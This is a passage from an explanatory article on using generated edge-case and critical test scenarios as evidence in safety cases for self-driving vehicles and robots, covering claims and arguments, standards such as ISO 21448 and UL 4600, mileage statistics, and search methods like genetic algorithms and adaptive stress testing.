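# Using generated edge-case scenarios as evidence in safety cases for self-driving vehicles and robots

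## What a safety case is and why developers generate test scenarios

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear, offshore and railway operators wrote safety cases for decades before self-driving cars existed. Developers of automated driving systems (ADS) and some makers of mobile robots now write them too. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver while engaged. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes its safety case as a formal explanation of how it decides that a system is safe enough for public roads. Its goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk but doesn't specify how much. Regulators have also adopted the idea, including the authorities that apply UN Regulation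 No. 185. Much of the evidence now comes from situations that nobody has driven, which developers generate with software and run in a simulator.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city. Its top claim might read: software release 14, on this model of car, is acceptably safe for carrying passengers on the city's streets, at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, without snow. Nobody can test that sentence directly, so the engineers break it into smaller claims, roughly one for each hazard. One of them is that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, wherever a careful driver could have avoided it. (A claim can also concern a crash rate, which calls for different tests.)

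The evidence for the pedestrian claim might be 20,000 simulated runs, forty runs with a dummy on a closed track, and measurements of how early the sensors detect a half-hidden person. The argument is the reasoning that leads from those results to the claim. Its premises are that the simulated runs cover the speeds and distances that occur in the city, that the simulator's results match the track results wherever engineers compared them, and that the taxis run the same software that was tested. A sceptical assessor will usually challenge the argument. All 20,000 results can be accurate records of the simulation and still fail to support the claim if the simulated pedestrian comes into view half a second earlier than a real one would.

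The parts of the top claim about streets, speed and snow describe the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developer designed the system. The ODD limits what the company has to prove. The company need not show that the taxi drives well in snow, but it must show that the taxi detects snow and stops operating. Testers also use the ODD to decide what to vary. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, treat it as the source of test parameters for both robots and cars. A warehouse robot's ODD would cover aisle widths, floors and lighting, and testers might check that the robot keeps a minimum distance from obstacles under those conditions.

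The exact wording of the operational design domain (ODD) matters. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) equates the ODD with nominal conditions, which include the assumption that everything moving on the road obeys the traffic rules. A pedestrian who steps out mid-block may well be breaking them. If so, a literal reading puts the pedestrian outside the ODD and the company owes no evidence about the case, which would be absurd for a city taxi.

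### From a description to a runnable test

Test engineers describe situations at three levels of detail: functional, logical and concrete. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found this to be the most common classification in the surveys they reviewed. A functional scenario is a description in words: a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into the path of the car. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range or a distribution. For the van, three will do to begin with:

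- vehicle speed, from 20 to 50 km/h;
- distance at appearance, from the car's front bumper to the pedestrian's line of travel at the moment the pedestrian comes into view, from 5 to 40 m;
- walking speed, from 0.5 to 3 m/s, the upper end being a running child.

A concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter, so a simulator can run it. For example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h when a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s steps into its path 12 m ahead. If the ADS needs half a second to detect the pedestrian and start braking, and the car then slows at 7 m/s², the car travels 5.6 m before the brakes act and needs another 8.8 m to stop. The total is 14.4 m, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. At 30 km/h, with everything else the same, it stops almost 3 m short.

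Walking speed also matters, though less obviously. If a pedestrian steps out from the edge of a van, 1 m from the path of a car that is 5 m away and travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers the 5 m in 0.36 seconds, before the brakes take effect. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses only half of the gap, so the front of the car passes before they reach its path, but a child running at 3 m/s is already in front of the car.

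Because the parameters interact, testers cannot rely on varying them one at a time to find the dangerous combinations. They could test all thousand concrete scenarios produced by three parameters with ten values each, but ten such parameters produce ten billion. Hodge and colleagues call it infeasible to write a comprehensive set by hand, so testers need a procedure for choosing scenarios. Any such procedure, from random sampling to a learned model, is a scenario generator.

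In a real case similar to this example, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, and NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. NHTSA's notice also mentions the school drop-off hour, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. These cues lead a careful driver to slow down before anyone appears, but a logical scenario with three parameters contains none of them.

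### Edge cases and critical scenarios

An edge case is a situation that the system rarely meets in normal operation, whether or not it is dangerous. A critical scenario is one in which a collision or other harm is likely unless the system acts promptly. A man in a dinosaur costume waiting quietly at a bus stop is an edge case but not a critical scenario. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is a critical scenario but hardly an edge case in a dense city, since Waymo says that such appearances "happen regularly" for a fleet of its size. A scenario can also be both, as when the man in the costume runs out from behind the van.

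Many papers merge rarity and danger. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no agreed definition of an edge case. They count safety-critical scenarios as a subset of one kind of edge case, which would make the parked van scenario an edge case however common it was. Hodge and colleagues keep rarity and danger separate and allow a typical scenario to be critical.

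Rahmani and colleagues quote a narrower definition from the safety engineer Philip Koopman and his co-authors, who define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. "Rare" here means that the situation occurs often enough to cause problems for a full-scale fleet but is missing from the design so far. Koopman's group accepts the odd consequence that a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it. Later work cited in the review adds novelty to the definition, since e-scooters were an edge case when they first appeared but soon were no longer rare. That work also reserves "edge case" for one parameter at its limit and "corner case" for an unusual combination of ordinary values. By that definition, the pedestrian 12 m ahead of a car at 40 km/h would be nearer to a corner case, but most authors use the two terms interchangeably.

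A safety case needs to distinguish rare scenarios from critical ones, because a test report can list many edge cases in which the car never had to avoid anything. A large number of critical scenarios can also mislead. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating them ignore the vehicle's physical limits and so produce tests that no vehicle could pass. One such test puts a running child 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, which needs nearly 14 m to stop even if it reacts instantly. They call failing a vehicle on such a test a false rejection. The opposite mistake is false acceptance, where the tests are so easy that a vehicle can pass without changing its behaviour.

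If a test starts with the car already travelling at 50 km/h beside a row of parked vans, the software has no choice over that initial speed. The collision may be physically unavoidable from that moment, but the software might have avoided it by slowing down ten seconds earlier.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. An example is a working camera that fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. A brake failure would instead fall under the older ISO 26262. Hodge and colleagues describe ISO 21448 as sorting scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. This gives four areas, shown here with invented results for the parked van.

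| Area | Scenarios | Parked-van example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | Pedestrian appears 30 m ahead at 30 km/h; engineers have run the test and the car stops |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Pedestrian appears 12 m ahead at 40 km/h; engineers know that the car hits at 21 km/h |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | Pedestrian appears 12 m ahead at 30 km/h, but a low sun delays detection by a second; nobody has tried it |
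| 4 | Unknown, safe | The van sells ice cream and plays a tune; nobody has tried it, and the car would cope |

Verification concentrates on area 2, where testers look for the boundary between the conditions the system fails in and those it can handle. Validation concentrates on area 3, and developers then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Hodge and colleagues place edge cases in area 3, but this is only a loose fit, because a quite common situation also belongs there if the engineers have overlooked it.

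In the standard's terms, the low sun in the table is a triggering condition, a specific set of circumstances that exposes a gap between what the system does and what it should do, and so leads to a hazard. A triggering condition is different from what makes the scenario critical. The pedestrian stepping into the road would require any driver to respond quickly, and the low sun makes this particular system respond too late. A combination of circumstances can also be a triggering condition. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that causes a robot trouble only when other obstacles are in particular places.

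Developers generate scenarios largely to move situations from area 3 into area 2, where engineers can work on them. How well this works depends on what the generator can vary. A generator that varies only vehicle speed, distance and walking speed will not produce a scenario with the low sun, however many times it runs.

### Why road miles fall short

The obvious alternative is to drive the car on real roads and count what goes wrong. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, contains the classic calculation of how long that takes.

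If each trial independently has a chance p of failure, the chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n trials without a failure would still happen 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The human benchmark in the study was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial and each death is a failure, vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the benchmark rate) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the benchmark. The trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported the same figures at the time.

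A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating other levels of reliability could take up to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide the evidence before a car went on sale.

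Waymo's fleet has since driven that kind of distance. The company counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and in October Alphabet's chief executive said the cars had passed 300 million autonomous miles (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026, a Chinese news item). This is a lot of evidence about the more frequent kinds of harm. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But Waymo collected those miles by carrying passengers, after it had already judged the cars safe enough to carry them.

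Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate count of them, so readers cannot assume that its 275 million miles were failure-free. Smaller fleets are much further from having enough miles. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but Kothari (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the figure may include miles with a human supervisor. Ten million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate in the RAND calculation.

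A problem that is harder to solve is that the 3/n rule assumes the same p in every trial, and each software release can change p. Waymo's published totals pool all its releases, since separating them would weaken the statistics. The pooled totals are reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but they are weaker evidence about next week's release. If a new release has driven 20 million miles without a death, the rule applied to those miles alone gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles.

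A new release usually shares most of its code with the last, so throwing away all the earlier miles would be too strict. A researcher who reworked the RAND calculation with colleagues explained their approach in a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, under the heading *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They ask how much a record of safe driving adds to the confidence that the developer already had good grounds for, and their later work allows for changes in the car or its use. Strong claims are still hard to prove, and the answer depends heavily on how good those prior grounds were. Waymo makes a similar distinction, using crash statistics to measure the effect of its service to date and basing decisions to release new software on its safety case.

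Generated scenarios supply part of those prior grounds. The company in the example can rerun its 20,000 parked-van tests on release 15 before any passenger gets in. It can also concentrate on events that are rare in road driving. Zhou and colleagues trace the field's turn to scenario-based testing, from 2017 on, to the RAND result. However, twelve collisions in 20,000 runs is a share of the situations that the generator produced. To convert it into collisions per mile, the company also needs road data on exposure, meaning how often pedestrians step out from behind vans in that city and at what speeds and distances.

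## Choosing the claim that generated tests are meant to support

Before generating anything, the company in the example has to decide which of four claims its 20,000 parked-van runs are meant to support. The claims are listed here from weakest to strongest. Each claim below the pass claim also needs the premises of the pass claim and of any rows in between.

| Claim | Parked-van version | Premises | What would defeat it |
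|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Release 14 hits a pedestrian whom it should have avoided, in this one situation | The situation can occur in the ODD; the simulator is faithful in this run; a careful driver would have avoided the collision | The real car stops when engineers repeat the run on a track |
| Pass | Release 14 passes these 20,000 scenarios | The simulator is faithful in all of them; the pass criterion is strict enough | The simulated pedestrian comes into view too early |
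| Coverage | The scenarios it passes cover the city's parked-van situations reasonably well | The list of conditions is complete; the car behaves between the tested values as it does at them | A low sun, which nobody put on the list |
| Rate | Release 14 has fewer than one avoidable parked-van collision per 10 million miles | The company knows the exposure to each kind of situation | Pedestrians step out ten times as often as the road data suggest |

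The failure claim depends on what the software should have done. Most human drivers travelling at 40 km/h would also have hit the pedestrian who appears 12 m ahead, since few start braking within half a second. The collision reveals a defect only if the software itself chose that speed beside a row of vans, so the test record has to state when the software took control.

A pass can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the pedestrian appears 35 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h and walks briskly across. The lane is clear about two seconds before the car arrives, so a car that never detected the pedestrian would also pass. To avoid such false acceptances, Li and colleagues would count a pass only if the situation forces the car to do something observable, such as braking. The company might have to drop thousands of its 20,000 passes under that rule.

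Companies can easily overstate coverage. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported 100% coverage of five parameters from just over 1,000 scenarios, such as a child running out between vehicles. They counted each parameter's values separately. The parameters had 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, so nine well-chosen scenarios could have included every value and scored 100% too, even though there are 15,120 possible combinations. They also reported testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative.

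A rate claim depends on exposure, meaning how often the vehicle meets the situation in question. Hawkins (2025) gives an example about stop signs in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. Engineers start with the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles and use the number it will meet in that distance to derive the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They also account for how many camera frames will show each sign and the distance the car needs to stop. The resulting requirement is that the software detects a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it.

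The same reasoning applies to the van. If the company allows one avoidable collision per 10 million miles and pedestrians step out 2,000 times in that distance, the car may hit at most one in 2,000. If they step out 20,000 times, the limit is one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, 20,000 runs without an avoidable collision would be enough to support the first limit but not the second, even if the generated situations were distributed exactly as they are on the street.

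### One failure against many passes

The company's pedestrian claim covers every case that a careful driver could have avoided, so a single confirmed counterexample disproves it, but no number of passes can prove it. Engineers can also check whether the simulator was right about one failure by repeating it on a track with a dummy. They cannot repeat 20,000 passes this way, so they have to trust the simulator's results for most of them.

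Strigini (2021) describes the same asymmetry for deaths on the road. Suppose a developer wants to show that its car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles, and the car has driven one million. A death in that distance would be strong evidence that the car does not meet the target, because a car that did would have only about a 1% chance of killing someone. But a million miles without a death tells the developer little, since a car with ten times the target death rate would drive that far without killing anyone about 90% of the time.

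However, how much a failure matters depends on the claim and on how often the situation occurs. One avoidable collision disproves the claim that a vehicle never has one, but a claim that it has at most one per 10 million miles can still be true if the situation is rare enough. Once engineers have fixed the defect, passing the same test shows only that the fix works in that scenario.

Passing a test would be better evidence about untested situations if automated cars behaved consistently. Li and colleagues describe two kinds of consistency that most test methods assume. A "rational" system that passes a hard test also passes easier ones, so a car that stops for a pedestrian 12 m ahead also stops for one 15 m ahead at the same speed. A "determinate" system that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if the test began at any point along the way. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available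 autopilots and found that most had neither property. They concluded that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees about an autopilot's essential properties.

Their result doesn't necessarily apply to a commercial fleet, whose software may be more consistent. But the company can check its own car with little extra work, by taking scenarios the car passed and rerunning them with slightly easier values and from later starting points. If the easier runs produce collisions, the company can't assume much about untested scenarios that fall between the ones it tested.

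### The argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way to diagram a safety argument. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that a "goal" is a claim, a "solution" is a piece of evidence, and a "strategy" is the reasoning that connects them. The notation also has boxes for context. In words, the parked-van argument might run as follows.

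- Goal 1: On the streets in its ODD, release 14 does not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, wherever a careful driver could have avoided it.
- Context: the ODD, and a written model of what a careful driver does.
- Strategy: show that the release passes in simulation, and that the simulated results hold for the street.
  - Goal 2: Release 14 avoids the pedestrian in every generated run in which the model driver does. Solution: the log of 20,000 runs.
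  - Goal 3: For these scenarios, the simulator gives the outcome that the real car would. Solution: forty track runs, each compared with a simulation of the same run.
  - Goal 4: The generator varies every condition that changes the outcome on the city's streets. Solution: a hazard analysis and recordings of real traffic.
  - Goal 5: Between the tested values, the car behaves as it does at them. Solution: reruns with easier values and later starts.

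The strategy connecting goal 2 to goal 1 extrapolates from the test to the road. The log can settle goal 2, which concerns only the simulator. Goal 1 concerns the street, and it follows only if goals 3, 4 and 5 are also true. If a company deleted those three, the diagram would still look complete, with a goal, a strategy and a solution. In GSN, a small diamond under a goal marks it as not yet supported, and goal 4 should have one until somebody has looked for conditions such as a low sun.

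Wagner and Carlan call a safety argument valid if its premises would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The full parked-van argument could be valid and still unsound, for example if the simulator renders every street at noon. A reader couldn't see that flaw from the GSN diagram. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says more generally that the notation shows how an argument fits together but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

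Even careful work can pair a claim with evidence that doesn't support it. Hodge and colleagues drew a GSN argument for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. Their safety requirement is zero collisions, although they also describe the goal as making the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Their generated tests produce a log of failures and collisions, a list of newly found edge cases and a hazard report, all of which are good evidence of what is wrong with the robot. But even one logged collision means the robot does not meet the zero-collision requirement, so the argument that it does can begin only after the robot has been trained further or given safety monitors, and then tested again.

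### What the standards and SACE require

The American safety organisation UL (2023) publishes UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety argument of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Its scope includes the effects of "imprecise, inaccurate, or incomplete simulation models" and of biased test data, so a developer has to deal with goals 3 and 4 somewhere in its argument. Much of the standard consists of prompts, or topics the developer must consider. Koopman, who led the standard's development, described it as a list of "Did you think of that?" items in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (Mobility Engineering). The items range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh asphalt.

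A developer can answer a prompt by excluding the condition from the ODD, but then has to argue that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example of snow, the developer has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that unforecast snow will be rare enough to make the risk from such stops acceptable. The taxi company would have to make the same kind of argument to exclude low sun.

UL 4600 does not specify how many scenarios are enough. UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, and calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. A conformance report therefore doesn't mean anyone outside that team has examined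 the simulator.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a specification for AI in production road vehicles, published in December 2024. Hodge and colleagues write that it "mandates" generating synthetic edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model and to test how well the model generalises. That reading looks too strong, because ISO's official summary of the specification contains no such requirement. According to the summary, the specification describes safety-related properties that developers can use to build a convincing claim, and it gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, which would include a scenario generator built on a language model.

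The binding requirements that Hawkins lists for AI safety requirements and system design do not call for synthetic scenarios either. They do require developers to trace each AI safety requirement to a source, which can be a critical scenario or a triggering condition, and to report any part of the input space where the AI falls short. Generated tests can help with both. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, likewise find that PAS 8800 requires traceability without prescribing a method, and Hodge and colleagues themselves call it non-prescriptive about implementation. A company that wants to cite PAS 8800 as requiring synthetic scenarios should quote the exact clause, most likely from the chapters on data or on verification and validation.

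Hodge and colleagues see a use for generated scenarios in three of the eight stages of SACE, the University of York's method for assuring autonomous systems in complex environments: discovering hazardous interactions with the surroundings (stage 2), testing at the boundaries of the ODD (stage 7) and verifying the behaviour of the whole system (stage 8). A developer needs only failure claims in stage 2, but stage 8 requires passed tests and some argument about coverage. SACE encourages simulation for that purpose, but Hodge and colleagues say it gives little guidance on how to do it.

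### How assessors grade the evidence

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) sets out a three-stage method and applies it to safety cases from several developers. The assessor examines the argument by tracing it to safety cases that others have already reviewed, and then evaluates the quality of the evidence in a separate, structured process. This order is sensible because the assessor has to know which claim 20,000 test runs are meant to support before judging whether they are good evidence.

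Waymo engineers Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) published their own scoring tables in *Assessing a Safety Case*, which give each claim two kinds of score. Procedural support measures whether the company has a defined process, and implementation support measures whether it can show that it applied that process. They score the status of each piece of evidence separately. For the van, an assessor might find a sound written procedure for comparing the simulator with the track, but records of the comparison for release 13 only. The procedural score would then be high and the implementation score for release 14 low. Schnelle and colleagues call the method a starting point that is "not conclusive on its own", and they use the results mainly for internal decisions.

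Outside audits can also focus on process. CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings* (2025) reports that auditors interviewed Waymo staff and found that its safety case programme followed an industry best practice and the international standard ISO 15026-2. This finding concerns how Waymo manages its safety case and does not establish whether any particular claim about pedestrians is true.

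Wagner and Carlan add a check that continues after launch. They give claims safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to reveal that a claim may be false. The company could record how long its taxis take to detect half-hidden pedestrians on real streets. If the simulated car always needed half a second and the real ones often need a full second, goal 3 fails and the 20,000 passes lose most of their value as evidence. Wagner and Carlan would let such a violation trigger remedies as severe as grounding the fleet.

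### Finding hazards, and finding none

There are good reasons to use generated tests mainly to find hazards. Concluding from a failed test that a hazard exists takes few premises, and engineers can check them one by one. Many generators deliberately search for situations likely to cause failures. These situations differ from ordinary traffic, so pass rates on them cannot be used as estimates of pass rates on the road. Nolte and colleagues add that developers can never foresee every situation in an open world, so goal 4 always remains partly unproven. On this view, the useful product of the 20,000 runs is a list of defects to fix.

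A thorough search that finds nothing should still count as some evidence against a defect. Nolte and colleagues cite Koopman's description of good engineering as building a strong prior belief that a system is safe, which testing then confirms or refutes. Bayes' rule shows how much an empty search should add. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the release has a serious parked-van defect, and let d be the chance that the search would find such a defect if it existed. If the search never raises false alarms, an empty result lowers the chance of a defect to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). When p is 20%, that chance falls to about 2.4% if d is 90%, but only to about 15% if d is 30%.

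So the reply is correct only if the search could have found the defect. A company that counts empty searches as evidence also has a reason to prefer a weak generator, because a weak generator is more likely to find nothing. The company needs an estimate of d that doesn't depend on its own optimism, and it can get one by planting known faults in the software and counting how many the search finds. If the generator never varies the light, d is zero for the low-sun defect. In that case, 20,000 clean runs don't change the probability that the defect exists, and the company will need other evidence, such as camera trials at dusk.

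## Methods for generating rare and dangerous scenarios

A generator's chance of finding a given defect depends on how it chooses its tests. Some generators draw situations at random, which shows how often the car fails. Others search for collisions, which finds more failures but doesn't show how common they are. The material developers start from, such as a hazard analysis, recorded traffic or crash reports, also limits the kinds of danger a generator can produce.

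### Sampling a logical scenario at random

The simplest generator turns a logical scenario into a concrete one by drawing a value for each parameter. Suppose the company does this for the parked-van scenario, drawing vehicle speed, distance at appearance and walking speed uniformly from their ranges. Suppose also that release 14 has an undetected fault. The software first classifies anyone walking slower than 0.8 m/s as standing still, so it takes 1.5 seconds to start braking instead of the usual 0.5 seconds.

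In 1,000 random tests, the car hits the pedestrian about 140 times, assuming that it is 2 m wide and the pedestrian keeps walking. Most of these collisions have nothing to do with the fault, because the pedestrian appears too close for even a faultless car to stop. To pick out the others, engineers need a rule for how much room the car should have had. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use one for cars on a highway. For an obstacle with no speed along the road, such as a crossing pedestrian, their formula reduces to

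d_safe = vτ + v²/(2a) + d_min

where v is the car's speed, τ its reaction time, a its braking deceleration and d_min a fixed margin. With their values of 0.2 seconds, 5 m/s² and 5 m, the pedestrian has to appear at least 13.6 m ahead at 30 km/h, 19.6 m at 40 km/h and 27.1 m at 50 km/h. Only about 16 of the 140 collisions meet this condition, and all 16 involve a slow walker.

Random tests also give an estimate of frequency, but only for situations drawn in the same way. Equal likelihood makes 12% of the simulated pedestrians slow. If only 1% of the city's pedestrians walk that slowly, 1,000 tests drawn from street data would contain one or two such collisions, and a small test run could easily miss the fault. Sampling from measured distributions therefore suits a rate claim, while uniform sampling is better for exploring the whole range. (Importance sampling can combine the two, by testing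 dangerous values more often and correcting for it afterwards.)

### Deriving scenarios from a hazard analysis

Random sampling can only vary the parameters that somebody has listed, and a hazard analysis helps to supply that list. Analysts start from a description of the system and its ODD, ask how each function could fail and under what circumstances, and write a logical scenario for each answer. For the failure "the car detects the pedestrian too late", they might identify a low sun, a dirty camera or a child shorter than the bonnet of the next parked car, each of which then becomes a parameter.

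Chandra Shekar and Arab automate the step from the analysis to the simulator. They describe each hazard in a fixed template that covers the type of situation, the actors, the surroundings, the triggering event and the parameter ranges. A language model then turns the description into Python code for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

The main benefit is that engineers can trace the link between every hazard and its tests in either direction. This suits a coverage claim, although the tests cover only the hazards the analysts listed. The paper's results are less useful than its method. One row of the results table records a collision even though the car never came closer than 30 m to the pedestrian.

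### Searching for the worst case

An optimiser uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. It needs a logical scenario and a score for how dangerous each run was. A genetic algorithm, for example, might start with 100 random parked-van tests, keep those with the highest scores, mix their parameter values, slightly alter some, and run the new batch. Ten batches make 1,000 tests, the same number as in the random set.

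The score determines what the search finds. Suppose the company scores each collision by the deceleration the car would have needed to avoid it. Successive batches then contain more tests in which a running child appears 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Avoiding that child would take about 19 m/s², nearly three times what the brakes can deliver. Almost every test in the last few batches ends in a collision, but none of those collisions involves the fault.

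If the company instead counts only collisions that satisfy the safe-distance rule and ranks them by impact speed, the search moves towards a slow walker who appears 27 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Release 14 hits this pedestrian at about 37 km/h, whereas a car without the fault would stop more than 6 m short. The first batch of 100 tests has about an 80% chance of containing at least one avoidable collision. If it contains none, every test scores zero and the optimiser has no basis for choosing the next tests, so developers usually give partial credit for near misses.

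The random set has 140 varied collisions, 16 of them caused by the fault. The optimised set may have several hundred collisions caused by the fault, nearly all alike, and their number mostly depends on how long the search continued after finding the first. The optimised set is good evidence for a failure claim, and it gives engineers plenty of examples for debugging.

If the search finds no failures, the company still cannot assume that the car would pass easier tests. Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested could pass a harder test but fail an easier one, and this car may do the same. At 40 km/h, release 14 stops for someone who appears 15 m ahead at a normal walking pace, but it hits a slow walker who appears 24 m ahead.

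Humeniuk's group compared search methods on two small learned driving controllers in a two-dimensional highway simulator, where another car tried to provoke a crash. A genetic algorithm found more valid collisions than random actions did. Whether it beat a reinforcement-learning adversary, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, depended on the reward. The genetic algorithm did better when the adversary earned the same reward for every collision, but worse when valid collisions earned a bonus. The best method trained an adversary with the bonus, then replayed its manoeuvres while a genetic algorithm varied the starting positions and speeds. This found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone.

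Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, searched a much larger system, Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. They read its planning code and extracted 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign. They could test 30 of these. They combined these 30 with the behaviour of one other vehicle to get 712 starting scenarios, from which a genetic algorithm produced 20,635 tests.

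The tests revealed 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 causes. At most 113 were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck or failed to complete its route or an emergency manoeuvre. In one clear fault, which accounted for only two collisions, Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 m ahead and could have stopped in about 6.5 m, but its path-smoothing software gave priority to comfort and prevented full braking. The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and the failures linked to those four disappeared.

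In a separate comparison that ran each method for nine hours, random testing found four distinct bugs and the full SafePlanner found ten. Removing either the genetic algorithm or the starting scenarios taken from the code reduced this to seven. Reading the code therefore helped about as much as the search did, but an outside assessor may not have the code. Kim and colleagues included no pedestrians in their tests, so their scenarios would have missed the parked-van fault.

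### Adaptive stress testing

The searches above favor severe failures over mild ones, regardless of how likely they are. Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents AST as a general framework and applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

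The method needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability model for disturbances. A disturbance is a small change that AST makes at each time step, such as a change in the pedestrian's pace or an error in the position that the sensors report. The method can therefore make a pedestrian hesitate or speed up during a run, whereas the three parked-van parameters stay fixed from the start. If a₁ to a_T are the disturbances in a run of T steps, the objective is to

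maximise log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(a_T), provided that the run ends in a collision.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best run is the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a collision. AST turns this objective into rewards for a reinforcement-learning program:

- at each ordinary step, log p(a_t), which is lower for less probable disturbances;
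- at a collision, zero, so that there is no further penalty;
- at the end of a run without a collision, a large penalty plus an amount that grows with the distance by which the car missed.

In adaptive stress testing (AST), a program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator advances one step and returns the new situation. The program then adjusts its choices according to a reward, and after many runs it can produce collisions on demand. In the study by Koren and colleagues, the simulated car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, and AST used this weakness to cause collisions.

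The distance term matters because probable disturbances usually lead to uneventful driving. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that, without the term, a program may learn to choose only probable disturbances and never find a failure. The paper's alternative, an exploration algorithm called Go-Explore, found collisions with pedestrians without any reward for getting close to them.

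AST also tends to find the same failure over and over. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used it to find 25 failures at a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. When they added a reward for differing from earlier failures, the number of pedestrian-caused failures fell to 15. Of the other ten, four involved a car braking too little for a pedestrian and six involved one car following another too closely.

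Those studies used simple driving models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics, which also supported the work. They simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck and added errors to its perceived position. They compared random errors with AST and with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. The diffusion model started from 500 random error sequences. The researchers repeatedly kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together and retrained the model on those.

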